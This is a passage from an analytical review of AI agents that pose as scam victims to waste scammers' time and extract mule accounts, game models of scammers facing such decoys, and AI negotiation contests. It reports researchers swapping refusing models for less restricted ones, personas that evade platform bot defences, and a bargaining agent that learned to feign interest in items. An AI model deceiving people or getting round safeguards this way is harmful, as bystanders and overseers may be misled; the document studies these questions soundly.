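Successful conversations averaged 23.4 messages and unsuccessful ones 6.9. Persistence explains part of this difference, as Siadati and colleagues infer, but disclosure also lengthens conversations. Scammers gave the account after about ten messages on average, so more than half of a typical successful conversation took place afterward, when a scammer expecting a payment had good reason to keep writing.

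The drop-off figures call for similar caution. The researchers recorded the longest pause in each conversation before the scammer wrote again. That pause lasted more than a day in 52% of conversations, more than a week in 13.5%, and more than 28 days in 5%. They describe this as a steep decline, but it also means that many scammers come back after going quiet. They suggest closing a conversation after 28 days of silence. The number of successful conversations is 466 in one part of the paper, 509 in another, and 33 in the analysis of pauses, so the finer comparisons deserve little weight.

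The agents also repeated phrases such as "could you please provide the bank account details" in many conversations, with little variation. Siadati and colleagues warn that this could expose the system. Game models address whether scammers will learn to screen out decoys.

The company that ran the system passed what it found to financial institutions and the authorities. The paper doesn't report how many of the accounts worked, how many the banks froze, or how quickly the scammers replaced them. Siadati is affiliated with the company Cybera Global. The researchers got the data under a confidentiality agreement from a platform they don't name, so outsiders can't easily check the counts.

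### ChatterBox and the slower scams

The email scammers wanted money within days, but in *romance-baiting*, also known as pig butchering, a scammer spends weeks building emotional trust before steering the victim into a fake investment. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) presents ChatterBox, a University of California San Diego system that holds conversations this long. Its main purpose is research, since complete transcripts of such scams are rare.

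The researchers drew five requirements from pilot tests. The invented victims must be believable, and they must attract scammers without approaching anyone. They must handle photos, voice notes and the passage of time, and be able to follow a scammer from one platform to another. People must also be able to oversee the conversations.

ChatterBox has 37 personas, 17 men and 20 women, aged from their thirties to their seventies. To avoid copying a real person, the researchers combined common first and last names and placed the personas in large American cities. A language model generated their jobs, families, finances and favourite shows. Each persona also has a set of artificial selfies of the same non-existent face. The prompt tells the model to play a lonely, trusting victim who is slow to reveal personal details and writes with imperfect grammar. It also forbids the model to answer trivia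 questions, which a chatbot would answer too easily.

In the pilots, the model had no clock, so it wished people good morning in the evening and ignored gaps of several days. The software now adds the local time and the name of the platform to every message, and the persona apologises if it has been away for long.

The prompt also contains two routines for drawing out information. When a scammer suggests moving to another app, the persona asks which apps they use, then insists on WhatsApp, perhaps claiming to have no storage space for anything else. When the scammer asks for money, the persona plays a keen but clumsy beginner. It says that one payment method after another has failed, to get the scammer to reveal another account each time. The persona refuses gift cards because bank and cryptocurrency transfers are easier to trace.

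OpenAI's models and Llama 3 often refused to give out personal details or go along with a scammer's requests, and their wordy replies led some scammers to ask whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers switched to DeepSeek-V3 and then Kimi-K2, Chinese models with fewer such restrictions. Apparently, safety training that makes a model harder for criminals to misuse can also make it less effective as a decoy.

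### Jason and the beautician

In one pilot conversation, the persona was Jason, a 53-year-old software engineer. A stranger claiming to be a Ukrainian beautician wrote to him on the social network Truth Social to compliment his posts. They exchanged a few details, and Jason admired a selfie. On day 5, the scammer asked to move to WhatsApp or Telegram.

On WhatsApp, the scammer wrote every day about meals and exercise. Jason sent an artificial selfie on request. The scammer shared a link about bitcoin, mentioned relatives who knew about investing, and offered to teach Jason. When Jason gave an invented bedtime, saying he tried to be in bed by 23:00, the scammer claimed to go to bed at around 23:30. El-Sayed and colleagues list this kind of mirroring among the ways to build rapport.

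Jason then let slip that he had a little over $300 in bitcoin. On day 12, after learning which iPhone he used, the scammer pressed him to install a trading app from outside the official app store, but Jason never did. The researchers stopped after 28 days, by which time the scammer was writing "I'm very worried about you".

### What ChatterBox collected

In a seven-week deployment in July and August 2025, 4,725 accounts that the researchers classed as scammers contacted the personas, and ChatterBox talked to 568 of them. The analysed conversations averaged 44 messages and 7.8 days, but these averages are inflated because the researchers excluded conversations of fewer than ten turns. The longest conversation ran to 487 messages over 46 days.

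Scammers asked to change platforms in 63% of conversations, and about a third moved to WhatsApp. Conversations that moved had a median of 55 messages for scammers from Bluesky and 73 for those from Truth Social, compared with about 20 for conversations that did not move. Moving may encourage scammers to invest more time, but more determined scammers may also be more likely to move.

The scammer revealed at least one trace of the operation, such as a link, an email address or a payment account, in 16.9% of conversations and in 36.9% of those that moved to WhatsApp. Much of this information was less useful than a mule account, since the links included ordinary social media profiles. Only 2.9% of conversations yielded a cryptocurrency address, and 3.7% yielded an account on the payment service Cash App. Both typically appeared after 70 or more messages, which supports the researchers' view that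 a system has to keep the scammer talking for a long time to see how these scams end.

An AI judge labelled the scammers' tactics. It found attempts to be liked, through flattery, shared interests or sympathy, in 95.7% of conversations, appeals to authority in 12.9% and urgency in 6.7%. The first figure may be somewhat high, because the judge had to choose at least one label every time and friendliness is an obvious default, but the contrast with urgency is still large. Real romance-baiters rely mainly on social content.

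Scammers also test their targets. One in five conversations included a request for a selfie, and many scammers asked outright whether the persona was real. Some used the word "alaye", which Nigerian scammers use to identify one another so they don't waste time trying to scam each other. ChatterBox replied that it didn't know the word, as a real victim probably would.

Human reviewers looked at each new message with the sender's name and picture, decided whether to engage, and picked a short greeting from a list. Later they could let the model reply by itself, but the software stopped for a check after every ten messages from the scammer and whenever the scammer asked for a selfie or a move to WhatsApp. The language model cost about $2 a day, but that excludes the phones, SIM cards and reviewers' time, which is likely the largest expense.

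The paper evaluates whether the system works and leaves its effect on scammers to future research. Y Combinator's company profile *BeeSafe AI* lists the paper's first two authors, Daniel Spokoyny and Nikolai Vogler, as founders of a business that sells undercover agents of this kind to banks, telecoms companies and governments. The paper doesn't mention the business, which dates from the same year and may have come after the paper. BeeSafe reports that it has found thousands of mule accounts and helped clients intercept scammers before victims paid, but gives no figure for the money saved.

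### Apate and the phone companies

The largest published numbers come from Apate, a Sydney company that Dali Kaafar founded in 2024 from research at Macquarie University. *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* (Lacsina) reports that, by the company's own count, its agents had held 2.5 million conversations and used up 17 years of scammers' time as of October 2026. The agents answer calls, texts and emails, follow phishing links and join groups where scammers advertise. *Апате відправляє агентів ШІ під прикриттям, щоб їх шахраї могли обдурити* (Сизов, 2026) lists banks, telecoms companies, government agencies and utilities as customers for the information the agents gather.

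Seventeen years of conversation, divided among 2.5 million conversations, averages about three and a half minutes each. The total is roughly what 75 people working full-time would log in a year. That is a real loss for scammers, but it is spread over more than one year and, presumably, many criminal groups.

Apate reaches scammers by phone in two ways. One is to set up numbers that belong to nobody. CommBank (2025), the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, describes a growing network of these numbers, placed where scammers will find them and answered by bots with varied ages, accents and Australian slang. The bank uses information the bots collect to send alerts and block scams. It mentions hundreds of thousands of diverted calls but gives no figures for accounts blocked or money saved.

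The other way is to divert calls meant for real customers. *Apate.ai*, a case study from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, describes a pilot with the Australian operator TPG Telecom. TPG's network sends calls it flags as high-risk to a bot instead of the customer. The pilot diverted more than 280,000 calls and wasted more than 100 days of scammers' time. The longest call lasted 54 minutes, but the average works out to about half a minute, so most callers must have hung up quickly. Lacsina puts TPG's later total at nearly 590,000 calls.

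Other telecoms companies have deployed or are planning similar agents. The software company Mobileum plans to combine its telecoms data platform with Apate's agents, according to Telecompaper's *Mobileum and Apate.ai partner on conversational AI agents*. Elisa Estonia has its own system that answers scammers' calls in place of a real person. It aims to make fraudulent calls too slow and costly to be profitable, according to Telecompaper's *Elisa Estonia implements AI system designed to combat scammers*. The announcement contains no results. In Russia, the operator T2 plans agents that pose as real people when talking to phone scammers, according to CNews' *Т2 запустит мощный ИИ, чтобы изводить телефонных мошенников* (2026).

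### Has anyone measured the losses prevented?

The TPG case study reports an estimate of more than $7.6 million in prevented losses, which works out to about $27 a call. The estimate uses a method from Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, but the case study doesn't show the calculation. Nobody followed the customers to see what they would have lost.

Even if $27 is a fair average loss for a scam call that gets through, the bots don't deserve most of the credit for the $7.6 million. TPG had to identify each call as suspicious before diverting it, so it could have protected the same customer by blocking the call. The bot adds half a minute of the scammer's wasted time and whatever information the caller gives away. That information may well be valuable, since TPG uses it to improve its detection, but the $7.6 million doesn't measure that value.

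*AI初创公司Apate用智能体伪装受害者接触电诈分子以收集情报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site TechCrunch, links Apate's information to a 76% fall in Commonwealth Bank's reported scam losses. The summary doesn't give the period or explain how anyone separated Apate's effect from everything else the bank was doing.

CommBank (2026) makes the more modest claim that AI helped cut customers' fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with the same half a year earlier. It lists Apate as one of several AI tools. The two percentages may cover different losses and periods. According to CommBank's *Australia's ecosystem approach to scams is attracting global attention* (2026), the bank spends over $1 billion a year on protection against scams, fraud, cyber threats and financial crime. Because so many other measures were running at the same time, neither fall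 can be credited to chatbots.

No outside researcher appears to have checked these figures, and all of them come from organizations that benefit if the technology looks good. Apate sells the technology and raised $8.15 million from investors in August 2026. Its partners want customers to feel protected. Macquarie University, which announced the pilot with the bank, spun Apate out. These interests do not make the figures false.

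A bank could get a better estimate fairly cheaply. For each mule account an agent uncovers, it could record whether its other systems had already flagged the account, then add up the payments it stopped only because of the agent. This would still overstate the benefit if scammers sent the same victims to another account, so the bank would also need to check whether those customers lost money later. Until someone publishes a count like this, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusions that agents can occupy scammers and can get a sizeable minority of them to reveal account details.

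### Is it wrong to deceive a scammer?

ChatterBox lies for weeks to scammers who haven't agreed to take part in a study. Spokoyny and colleagues justify this by arguing that the public has a strong interest in understanding these scams and that scammers choose to make contact. They also avoid identifying individuals, so the study itself shouldn't harm anyone. Their university's review board waived the usual informed consent requirement and approved the deception.

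Companies can't rely on all of that defence, because they pass on account details so that someone will act against the scammer. People who lie in order to steal have little ground for complaint when the target lies to them. But the case for these agents still rests on protecting other people, and an agent that only amused its operators would be harder to defend. The lack of evidence on losses therefore matters morally as well as commercially.

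The person talking to the agent may not be a scammer. A lonely man might write to a persona on Truth Social because he likes its posts, and come to care about someone who doesn't exist. As precautions, ChatterBox never writes first, and it stops when the other person stops. During the study, a human also had to approve the first ten interactions with each new contact and end any conversation that wasn't clearly a scam. Spokoyny and colleagues expect mistakes to be rare, but they don't report how many occurred.

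The email system carries a different risk because it writes first, and even an address caught in a spam trap may belong to someone whose account a scammer hacked. At TPG, a legitimate caller may reach a bot. The case study mentions a process that restores such calls in under 20 seconds. It also reports 98% detection accuracy but does not define accuracy. If 2% of the diverted calls were legitimate, that would be about 5,600 calls, some of them perhaps urgent.

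Bystanders can suffer in less obvious ways. A suspicious scammer could give the agent a stranger's account number, and the named holder of a real mule account may be a victim of identity theft. BeeSafe describes its information as "ground truth" because it comes directly from attackers, but attackers routinely lie. A bank that receives such a tip should investigate the account before freezing it.

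ChatterBox's personas also liked and reposted popular content, followed people and joined groups so that scammers would notice them, and the system took steps to avoid the platforms' bot defences. Real users saw this activity and had no reason to think it was fake. The paper's discussion of ethics doesn't cover these users. Thirty-seven fake accounts do little damage, but the harm would grow if every bank ran thousands of them.

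### Entrapment and privacy

Entrapment, in its usual legal sense, means that officials induce someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. The entrapment objection is fairly weak when a scammer starts the conversation and proposes the investment, but it gains some force when the decoy makes the offer. The agents in the email system often asked where they should send money, and ChatterBox's design lets a persona remark that a neighbour paid for a pool with cryptocurrency and say it wishes it knew how. Such a remark only speeds things up with a known scammer, but it could make a harmless chat with a stranger whose intentions are unclear look like a scam, so an agent ought to wait for the other person to bring up money.

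Scammers' messages also raise a privacy problem because they contain other people's information. A selfie may show someone whose photos the scammer stole, and a screenshot of a payment may name an earlier victim. ChatterBox's researchers removed contact details such as phone numbers and account names from their transcripts. Companies that run commercial systems have a stronger incentive to keep such details because they sell them. BeeSafe also uses its conversations to teach models about deception and manipulation. Such models might recognise a scam early, but one that has learned how to keep a suspicious person talking would be useful to scammers too.

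### Scammers who are victims themselves

Spokoyny and colleagues cite evidence that much of the labour behind romance-baiting is forced and supplied by traffickers. But their discussion of ethics treats the scammers their agent deceives as willing wrongdoers, and it doesn't consider what happens to a worker who spends 28 days talking to Jason and earns nothing. If managers punish workers for missing targets, the agent's success could get a worker beaten. Interviews with people who have worked in scam compounds are a better source on conditions there.

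The usual reply is that unprofitable scams will eventually reduce the demand for trafficked workers, and that a real person who refuses to pay harms the worker just as much. Nobody would tell that person to hand over their savings for the worker's sake. But a real target who sees through the scam usually leaves early, whereas an agent tries to stay as long as possible. The lost weeks hurt the worker, while losing a bank account more directly hurts whoever collects the money. This is a reason to design agents that get the account details and then end the conversation, and to be wary of judging them by the hours they waste.

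## Game models and simulations of scammers against AI decoys

Scammers have met few AI agents posing as victims so far, so deployments can't show what will happen once such decoys are common and scammers watch for them. Two papers approach the question with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati et al., 2026) models a scammer who doubts that the victim is real. *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier et al., 2026) leaves out that doubt and studies which conversational moves keep a caller on the line.

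### A scammer who doubts the victim

In Satyam and colleagues' model, the scammer talks to either a genuine victim or a decoy and doesn't know which. *Decoy prevalence*, written ρ, is the share of conversations that are with a decoy. The scammer knows this share, so at a prevalence of 30% they begin each conversation 70% confident that they have found a victim.

Every turn then produces a signal. Green looks like a real victim, yellow is ambiguous and red is suspicious. The researchers chose these probabilities themselves:

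| Signal | From a genuine victim | From a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 70% | 20% |
| Yellow | 25% | 50% |
| Red | 5% | 30% |

The scammer revises their confidence, *p*, by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

new *p* = P(signal | victim) × *p* / [P(signal | victim) × *p* + P(signal | decoy) × (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 0.70 and the signal is red. The numerator is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. The denominator adds the decoy's share, 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, for a total of 0.125. The new confidence is 0.035 / 0.125 = 0.28. A green signal would have raised confidence from 0.70 to 0.89, and a yellow one would have lowered it to 0.54.

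Satyam and colleagues say they wanted weak signals, so that suspicion would build over many turns. But the signals are not very weak, since a second red one takes the scammer from 28% down to 6%.

Confidence matters because the scammer reveals payment details only late. The conversation moves from trust-building to the story, then to a request for money, and finally to disclosure, where the scammer may name a mule account. In each round, the chance of getting past the trust-building stage is 1 / (1 + e^(−5(*p* − 0.40))), which is 82% when *p* is 0.70 and 35% when it is 0.28. The scammer can also quit at any point. The decoy can't observe *p*, so it chooses its moves based on the stage of the conversation and the scammer's last move.

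A program works out a strategy for each side by repeatedly improving one against the other until neither side can gain by changing its strategy. It then simulates 2,000 conversations at each setting, without using a language model to write any messages.

### When scamming stops paying

The scammer earns 100 points when a victim pays, loses 5 for every round spent on a decoy, and loses 20 for quitting. There is no penalty for time spent on a victim. The decoy earns 3 points a round and 150 for capturing an account. Satyam and colleagues chose the two rewards themselves, but tuned the two penalties to roughly fit the email deployment that Siadati and colleagues analysed. The two papers share three authors.

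At a decoy prevalence of 30%, scammers earn an average of 52.92 points per conversation with a victim and lose an average of 32.33 per conversation with a decoy. Their average across all conversations falls as decoys become more prevalent, and turns negative between 55% and 60%.

If those two averages stayed fixed, scammers would break even when 52.92 × (1 − ρ) = 32.33 × ρ, which gives ρ = 52.92 / 85.25, or about 62%. The simulated threshold is a little lower, which is odd because a scammer who adapts to more decoys should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

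The rule for moving between stages probably explains it. At a prevalence of 58%, the scammer starts with *p* at 0.42, and the chance of getting past trust-building in the first round drops from 82% to about 52%, even with a real victim who is ready to pay. Suspicion slows every conversation and makes the scammer abandon some real victims, losing 20 points each time, so the average victim conversation is worth less than 52.92. Satyam and colleagues don't break earnings down this way at higher prevalence, so this is an inference from their formulas. A real scammer with doubts might instead ask for the money sooner.

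### More decoys, fewer disclosures

Scammers quit earlier as decoys become more common, abandoning under 1% of conversations at 5% decoy prevalence and 77.6% at 80%. They disclose mule accounts only at the end of a conversation, so each decoy collects fewer of them. The last column is prevalence multiplied by the disclosure rate, except at 10% and 45% prevalence, where the figures come directly from the paper.

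| Decoy prevalence | Decoy conversations that capture an account | Accounts captured per 1,000 conversations of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.4% | 20 |
| 10% | 39% | 39 |
| 30% | 22.9% | 69 |
| 45% | 18% | 81 |
| 80% | 3.5% | 28 |

Intelligence-gathering peaks at a decoy prevalence of around 45%, while deterrence needs about 58%. A bank that wants account numbers would therefore choose a different number of decoys than a government that wants to make scamming unprofitable. The exact figures mean little, but the conflict is plausible, because a scammer who hangs up on anyone doubtful also hangs up on decoys.

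Across most of the range, about half of the real victims in the model still pay. Decoys help by occupying conversations that might have gone to victims, or by driving the scammer out of business, but they don't make the scammer any worse at cheating the people the scammer reaches. If the scammer can cheaply start more conversations to replace the wasted ones, the number of victims may not fall.

### An arms race with a head start

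Two more parameters, each from 0 to 1, describe the skill of each side. *Mimicry quality*, β, makes the decoy's signals more like a real victim's. At 0.5, a decoy gives a red signal 17.5% of the time instead of 30%, and a red signal lowers the scammer's confidence from 70% to 40% instead of 28%. *Detection skill*, γ, makes the decoy's and victim's signals easier to tell apart. At 0.5, one red signal lowers the scammer's confidence from 70% to 8%. When both parameters are zero, the probabilities in the first table apply, so even an unskilled scammer can tell decoys from victims to some extent.

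Detection alone is devastating for the decoys. As it goes from 0 to 1, the share of decoy conversations that capture an account falls from 22.9% to 2.4%. Mimicry alone, raised to 0.75, lifts that share to 51.8%. Satyam and colleagues report that when both sides improve at the same pace, the defender comes out ahead. These are the steps they list as equal:

| Detection skill | Mimicry quality | Decoy conversations that capture an account |
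|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 23.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 30.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 36.7% |

In the table, mimicry is ahead of detection at every step after the first, so the table shows only that defenders win if they improve faster. The definitions also favour defenders, since perfect mimicry leaves nothing to detect, however skilled the scammer is. Real scammers can use evidence from outside the conversation. Some of those who talked to ChatterBox asked for a selfie, and any scammer can check whether the money arrived.

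The arms race hardly affects scammers' profits, which stay between 12 and 20 points per conversation. Better mimicry tends to raise them. The paper attributes this to longer conversations bringing in more revenue per turn, but in this model scammers earn no revenue from any turn. The paper also reports baseline earnings of 28.03 points in one place and 14.81 in another, so small differences in profit are not very reliable.

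A more useful comparison is between a decoy that pushes for account details and one that never does. When scammers have zero detection skill, the decoy that pushes captures an account in 22.9% of conversations, and the other does so in 9.9%. At a detection skill of 0.25, the figures are 9.7% and 9.4%. How much the gap narrows depends on the assumption that probing multiplies the chance of a red signal by 1.8 (before rescaling), but the direction is plausible. The result is a warning for agents as repetitive as those in Siadati and colleagues' study.

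At the baseline prevalence of decoys, scammers might have little reason to become more suspicious. Against the pushy decoy, cautious scammers who quit early earned 21.95 points per conversation, while persistent ones who never quit earned 31.72. The persistent scammers also gave away an account in 33.1% of their conversations with decoys, compared with 9.9% for the cautious ones. While decoys are a minority, scammers can lose less by occasionally giving away an account than by losing real victims.

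### Ten moves on the telephone

Basta and colleagues begin with a call that a phone company has already identified as a scam and passed to a decoy. The caller wants the name, number, expiry date and security code on a payment card. The decoy has fake details and tries to keep the call going for up to 50 turns.

Each side has ten moves. The scammer can create urgency, claim authority, stir up emotion, offer a reward, probe for information, use jargon, reassure, build rapport, persist or hang up. The decoy can delay, give muddled answers, invent technical problems, question the caller's story, supply false information, follow instructions wrongly, change the subject, act naive, ask for proof of identity or try to draw information out of the caller. At every turn, an LLM reads the results of the current call and up to 20 earlier ones, picks a move for each side and writes a line to match. The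 LLM gets no further training, so it can learn only from these results.

After turn *t*, the scammer's payoff is

*U* = 1/(1 − *F*) + 5(1 − e^(−0.15*r*)) − 5*t*/50 + *W*

*F* is the share of the card details obtained so far, and *r* is the number of other personal details obtained, such as an address. *W* is a bonus of 15 for hanging up early or 100 for getting the full card details, and is otherwise zero. The program caps the first term at 100. A scammer who has half the card details and nothing else at turn 25 scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the call is going slightly badly for the scammer. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning the decoy's payoff is always −*U*.

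Basta and colleagues judge the decoys against a Nash equilibrium, the same kind of balance at which GAIA's training stops. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing at random and playing each option a third of the time, because an opponent can exploit any habit. For the phone game, they averaged the scammer's payoff for each pair of moves over all the turns where that pair occurred, then calculated the mix of moves that best protects the decoy against any scammer. A decoy close to that mix should be hard to exploit. This benchmark is attractive for dialogue agents in general because it doesn't simply reward long conversations.

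The paper reports 300 simulated calls, 100 each with GPT-4, Mixtral and DeepSeek, all now old models, with the same model playing both sides of each call. It names delay and counter-questioning as the best moves. Delay makes up 12% to 29% of the equilibrium mix for each model. Counter-questioning makes up 72% of DeepSeek's mix and 11% of Mixtral's. But supplying false information makes up 54% of GPT-4's mix and 24% of Mixtral's, so the case for ranking it second is about as good as the case for counter-questioning.

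### How much the equilibrium benchmark shows

The paper's main result is that the decoys' choices came 28.9% to 79.7% closer to equilibrium than "non-adaptive baselines", but the comparison is with a decoy that picks moves at random, which is a weak baseline. DeepSeek had the 79.7% result, and a decoy that only asked counter-questions would have come about 69% closer than the random decoy. DeepSeek's distance from equilibrium also fell by only 13.9% between its first and third batches of 25 calls. It seems to have favored asking questions from early on and to have improved only a little through learning.

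Basta and colleagues also report that the scammer won 88% of Mixtral's calls and 49% of GPT-4's, although Mixtral was closer to its equilibrium than GPT-4 was. These figures contradict their conclusion that decoys closer to equilibrium do better.

One problem is that the benchmark is calculated from the same calls it is meant to judge. DeepSeek used some moves in about 0.1% of its 4,200 turns, or roughly four times each, far too few to estimate how well they work against ten different scammer moves. The averages also ignore timing, so a move that the decoy tends to make late in a call is penalized for card details the decoy had already given away. The researchers acknowledge that they averaged over turns for simplicity. A fairer test would calculate the equilibrium from one large set of calls, with many different opponents, and then score an agent on another set.

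### Winning a card that doesn't work

Scammers "won" 178 of the 300 calls, but they got a full set of card details in only 48, and those details were invented. A scammer who spends 40 turns extracting a useless card number has wasted time, as the decoy intended, yet the zero-sum payoff counts this as a heavy defeat for the decoy. Handing over the details matters only because it ends the call, so the decoy fails if it does this on turn 5 but nearly succeeds if it holds out until turn 49.

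It isn't clear what happened in the other 130 wins. The paper lists hanging up as less than 0.1% of the scammer's moves, so almost no calls can have ended that way. With Mixtral, 24 of the 100 calls ended with full card details. At least 70 of the rest should then have run to the 50-turn limit, which would make the average at least 35 turns, but the paper reports 29, so some of these numbers must be wrong.

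Call length is the more meaningful measure. DeepSeek averaged 42 turns, up from 23 in an earlier system that used a fixed prompt, while GPT-4 averaged 35 in both. The researchers estimated the earlier figures from that system's published results, so factors other than the choice of moves may have contributed to the results.

A language model playing a scammer also doesn't need to earn money. Two of the three models chose reassurance for at least 60% of their moves as the scammer, which is patient behaviour for someone making no progress. A human caller might well hang up on a decoy that answers seven times out of ten with a question about his story, since people who have spotted a scam behave that way. The scammer's suspicion is the main obstacle in Satyam and colleagues' model, but that model has no dialogue. Nobody has yet combined simulated dialogue with a model of the scammer's suspicion.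 Dali Kaafar, the founder of Apate, is one of Basta's co-authors, and the company's real calls would be an obvious place to test whether counter-questioning works on people.

### How firm is the threshold?

Satyam and colleagues warn that their break-even point is specific to their baseline settings and doesn't predict real-world outcomes. They also argue that the general pattern holds for any payoffs that meet four conditions. Three of these compare the decoy's reward for capturing an account with the scammer's gains or costs. The scammer doesn't receive that reward, so its size can't directly affect when scamming stops being profitable.

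The break-even point depends on the value of a payment compared with the cost of a wasted round. In the model, one payment covers 20 rounds with decoys. If a payment were worth ten times as much and everyone otherwise behaved as they do at 30% prevalence, the break-even point would rise from 62% to about 94%. That may be more realistic for romance-baiting, where a single victim can lose their savings.

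Other changes lower the threshold. Over half of the model's genuine victims pay, whereas many real people who answer a scammer never will. If only 5% of the real people in the model paid, the same arithmetic would put break-even at about 13%. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* argues that people who reply but never pay are already a scammer's main problem, and that absurd stories about West African riches help by driving away everyone except the most gullible. Herley also calculates in the paper that making victims ten times rarer among potential targets can cut the number a scammer finds by a factor of 1,000. Decoys would have to make up 90% of the pool to do that alone.

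A more basic difficulty is that the paper is about AI scammers, but its deterrent works by wasting scammers' time. Someone running automated scammers loses little when conversations drag on. When Satyam and colleagues cut the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth of its original value, average earnings rose from 29.3 to 40.1 points and scammers stopped quitting altogether. They also revealed accounts in 32.1% of decoy conversations, up from 21.8%. Against automated scammers, decoys may therefore be better at finding accounts than at deterrence.

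The value of those accounts depends on how easily scammers can replace them. Within a conversation, the model's scammer loses nothing by giving one away. Over a campaign, the scammer has 50 accounts and the defender has 1,000 email identities, and neither side can get more. All 16 simulated campaigns ended when the scammer ran out of accounts, after about 16 hours in one baseline run. The model can't be used to estimate how long a real campaign would last, because real scammers recruit new account holders, and the length would depend on what a replacement costs and how quickly it arrives.

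### How common decoys are now

At a decoy prevalence of 55% to 60%, there are 1.2 to 1.5 decoy conversations for every conversation with a real victim. Nobody has measured the actual prevalence, and *Beyond the Prank* (2026), a study of human scambaiters, calls the broader impact of scambaiting difficult to quantify.

Judging from the available numbers, the overall prevalence of decoys is probably a few percent at most, less than a tenth of the model's threshold. According to Thomson Reuters, one Australian phone company blocks 100,000 to 120,000 calls a day, so the 2.5 million conversations that Lacsina reports for Apate equal about three weeks of that company's blocked calls. The comparison is loose because a blocked call never becomes a conversation.

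If that phone company had a decoy answer every call it now blocks, scammers who dialled its customers might reach more decoys than people, which would give them good reason to dial another company's customers instead. Satyam and colleagues tested something similar by spreading the same number of decoys over eight times as many contacts. The scammer's average earnings rose from 27.3 to 51.8 points, and the campaign lasted almost four times as long.

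## Negotiation contests and experiments with AI bargainers

Unlike a decoy and a scammer, a buyer and a seller can usually make a deal, and both lose something if the talks fail. A bargaining agent therefore has a reason to be agreeable as well as demanding.

### What there is to bargain over

Each party has a *reservation price*, the worst price it will accept, which usually depends on its best alternative if the talks fail. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, use the example of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller is privately willing to accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer will pay up to $235,000. The range between those figures is the *zone of possible agreement*, and its width, $10,000, is the gain the two can share. At a price of $228,500, the seller gains $3,500 and the buyer gains $6,500.

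Moving the price towards the other party's limit is *claiming value*, and every dollar that one side claims comes from the other. *Creating value* means increasing the total gain for both sides, which requires a second issue besides price. Suppose the seller would pay $4,000 to stay in the house for another month, and the delay would cost the buyer only $1,000. If they agree to the delay and take $2,000 off the price, the seller gains $2,000 and the buyer gains $1,000. To find that trade, they have to tell each other what they care about, and people share that more willingly with someone they trust.

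Researchers trained programs to bargain before LLMs could do it from a prompt. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 typed conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls that each of them valued differently. They trained a model to imitate the conversations and then to earn points by bargaining with a copy of itself. Some of the resulting agents, without being programmed to do so, pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could give it up later as a concession.

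Training a model to score more points can also make its language worse if the same model chooses both the offer and the words. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, which introduced CraigslistBargain, a set of 6,682 conversations about second-hand goods. Their system reduces each message to a short code, such as "propose $50". One component picks the code for the reply, and another puts it into words. The researchers could then train the first component to seek a better price or a fairer split without making the language worse. The strategy planners in later donation agents follow the same design.

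### A contest between bargaining agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes the largest test of warmth in AI bargaining, a competition with 278 entrants, many of them experienced negotiators. Each entrant wrote instructions for an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers began every entry with a sentence telling the model to forget its prior knowledge of negotiation and rely on the entrant's advice.

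In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. Entrants saw their results and could revise their instructions before the final round, in which 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. The contracts covered several issues, so the agents could create value as well as claim it. Every agent negotiated with every other in both roles, for 180,098 negotiations in total. The organisers scored agents on value claimed, value created, the number of messages they needed and the impression they left on the other side.

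To measure warmth, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each entrant's instructions from 0 to 100 for how much they emphasised friendliness, empathy and understanding of the other party. The model also scored *dominance*, meaning firmness in pressing one's own interests. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the entries, and agreement with the model was good (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect). The scores are based on the instructions, not the agents' behaviour, but the agents appear to have followed them. In the transcripts, agents with warmer instructions asked more questions, expressed thanks more often and sounded more positive.

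The table compares two agents that are 50 points apart in warmth and equal in dominance. The figures, calculated from the paper's regression estimates, show the warmer agent's advantage or disadvantage.

| Negotiation | Own gain, all negotiations | Own gain, completed deals only | Joint gain, all negotiations | Joint gain, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | – | – |
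| Chair | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) | – | – |
| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | +338 points | +3 points (not significant) |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | +522 points | −7 points (not significant) |

Warmer agents earned more overall but usually less from each deal they closed. Failed negotiations explain the difference, because conceding a little loses far fewer points than failing to reach a deal. Only 63% of rental negotiations ended in a deal. Those earned about 2,700 points on average, while failed ones earned 500. An average agent that lost 90 points per deal would have to close about 76% of its negotiations to come out 226 points ahead.

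Joint gains follow the same pattern. Warm agents created more value overall because they reached a deal more often. Among completed deals, warmth made no clear difference to the value created, so warm agents don't seem to have found better trades.

Warm agents' lower gain per deal could mean that they concede more, or that they close deals with hard bargainers who would have reached no deal with a colder agent. Those extra deals would probably be on poor terms, which would lower a warm agent's average even if it conceded nothing extra to anyone. Comparing completed deals can't separate the two explanations.

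### What the contest shows about rapport

Vaccaro and colleagues also report that warm agents left their counterparts more satisfied. The counterparts were AI agents, which filled in a questionnaire designed for human negotiators. In the rental negotiation, 50 extra points of warmth raised satisfaction by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but by less than a twentieth of a point among completed deals. The AI counterparts rated nearly every completed deal at about 5.7, so most of the overall increase came from warmer agents reaching a deal more often.

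To check whether people would react the same way, the researchers gave a model 228 transcripts of human negotiators and asked it to guess their ratings. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.58 with the real ratings, which is respectable but leaves much of the variation in them unexplained. A person who learns that they overpaid may well care more about the price than these agents did.

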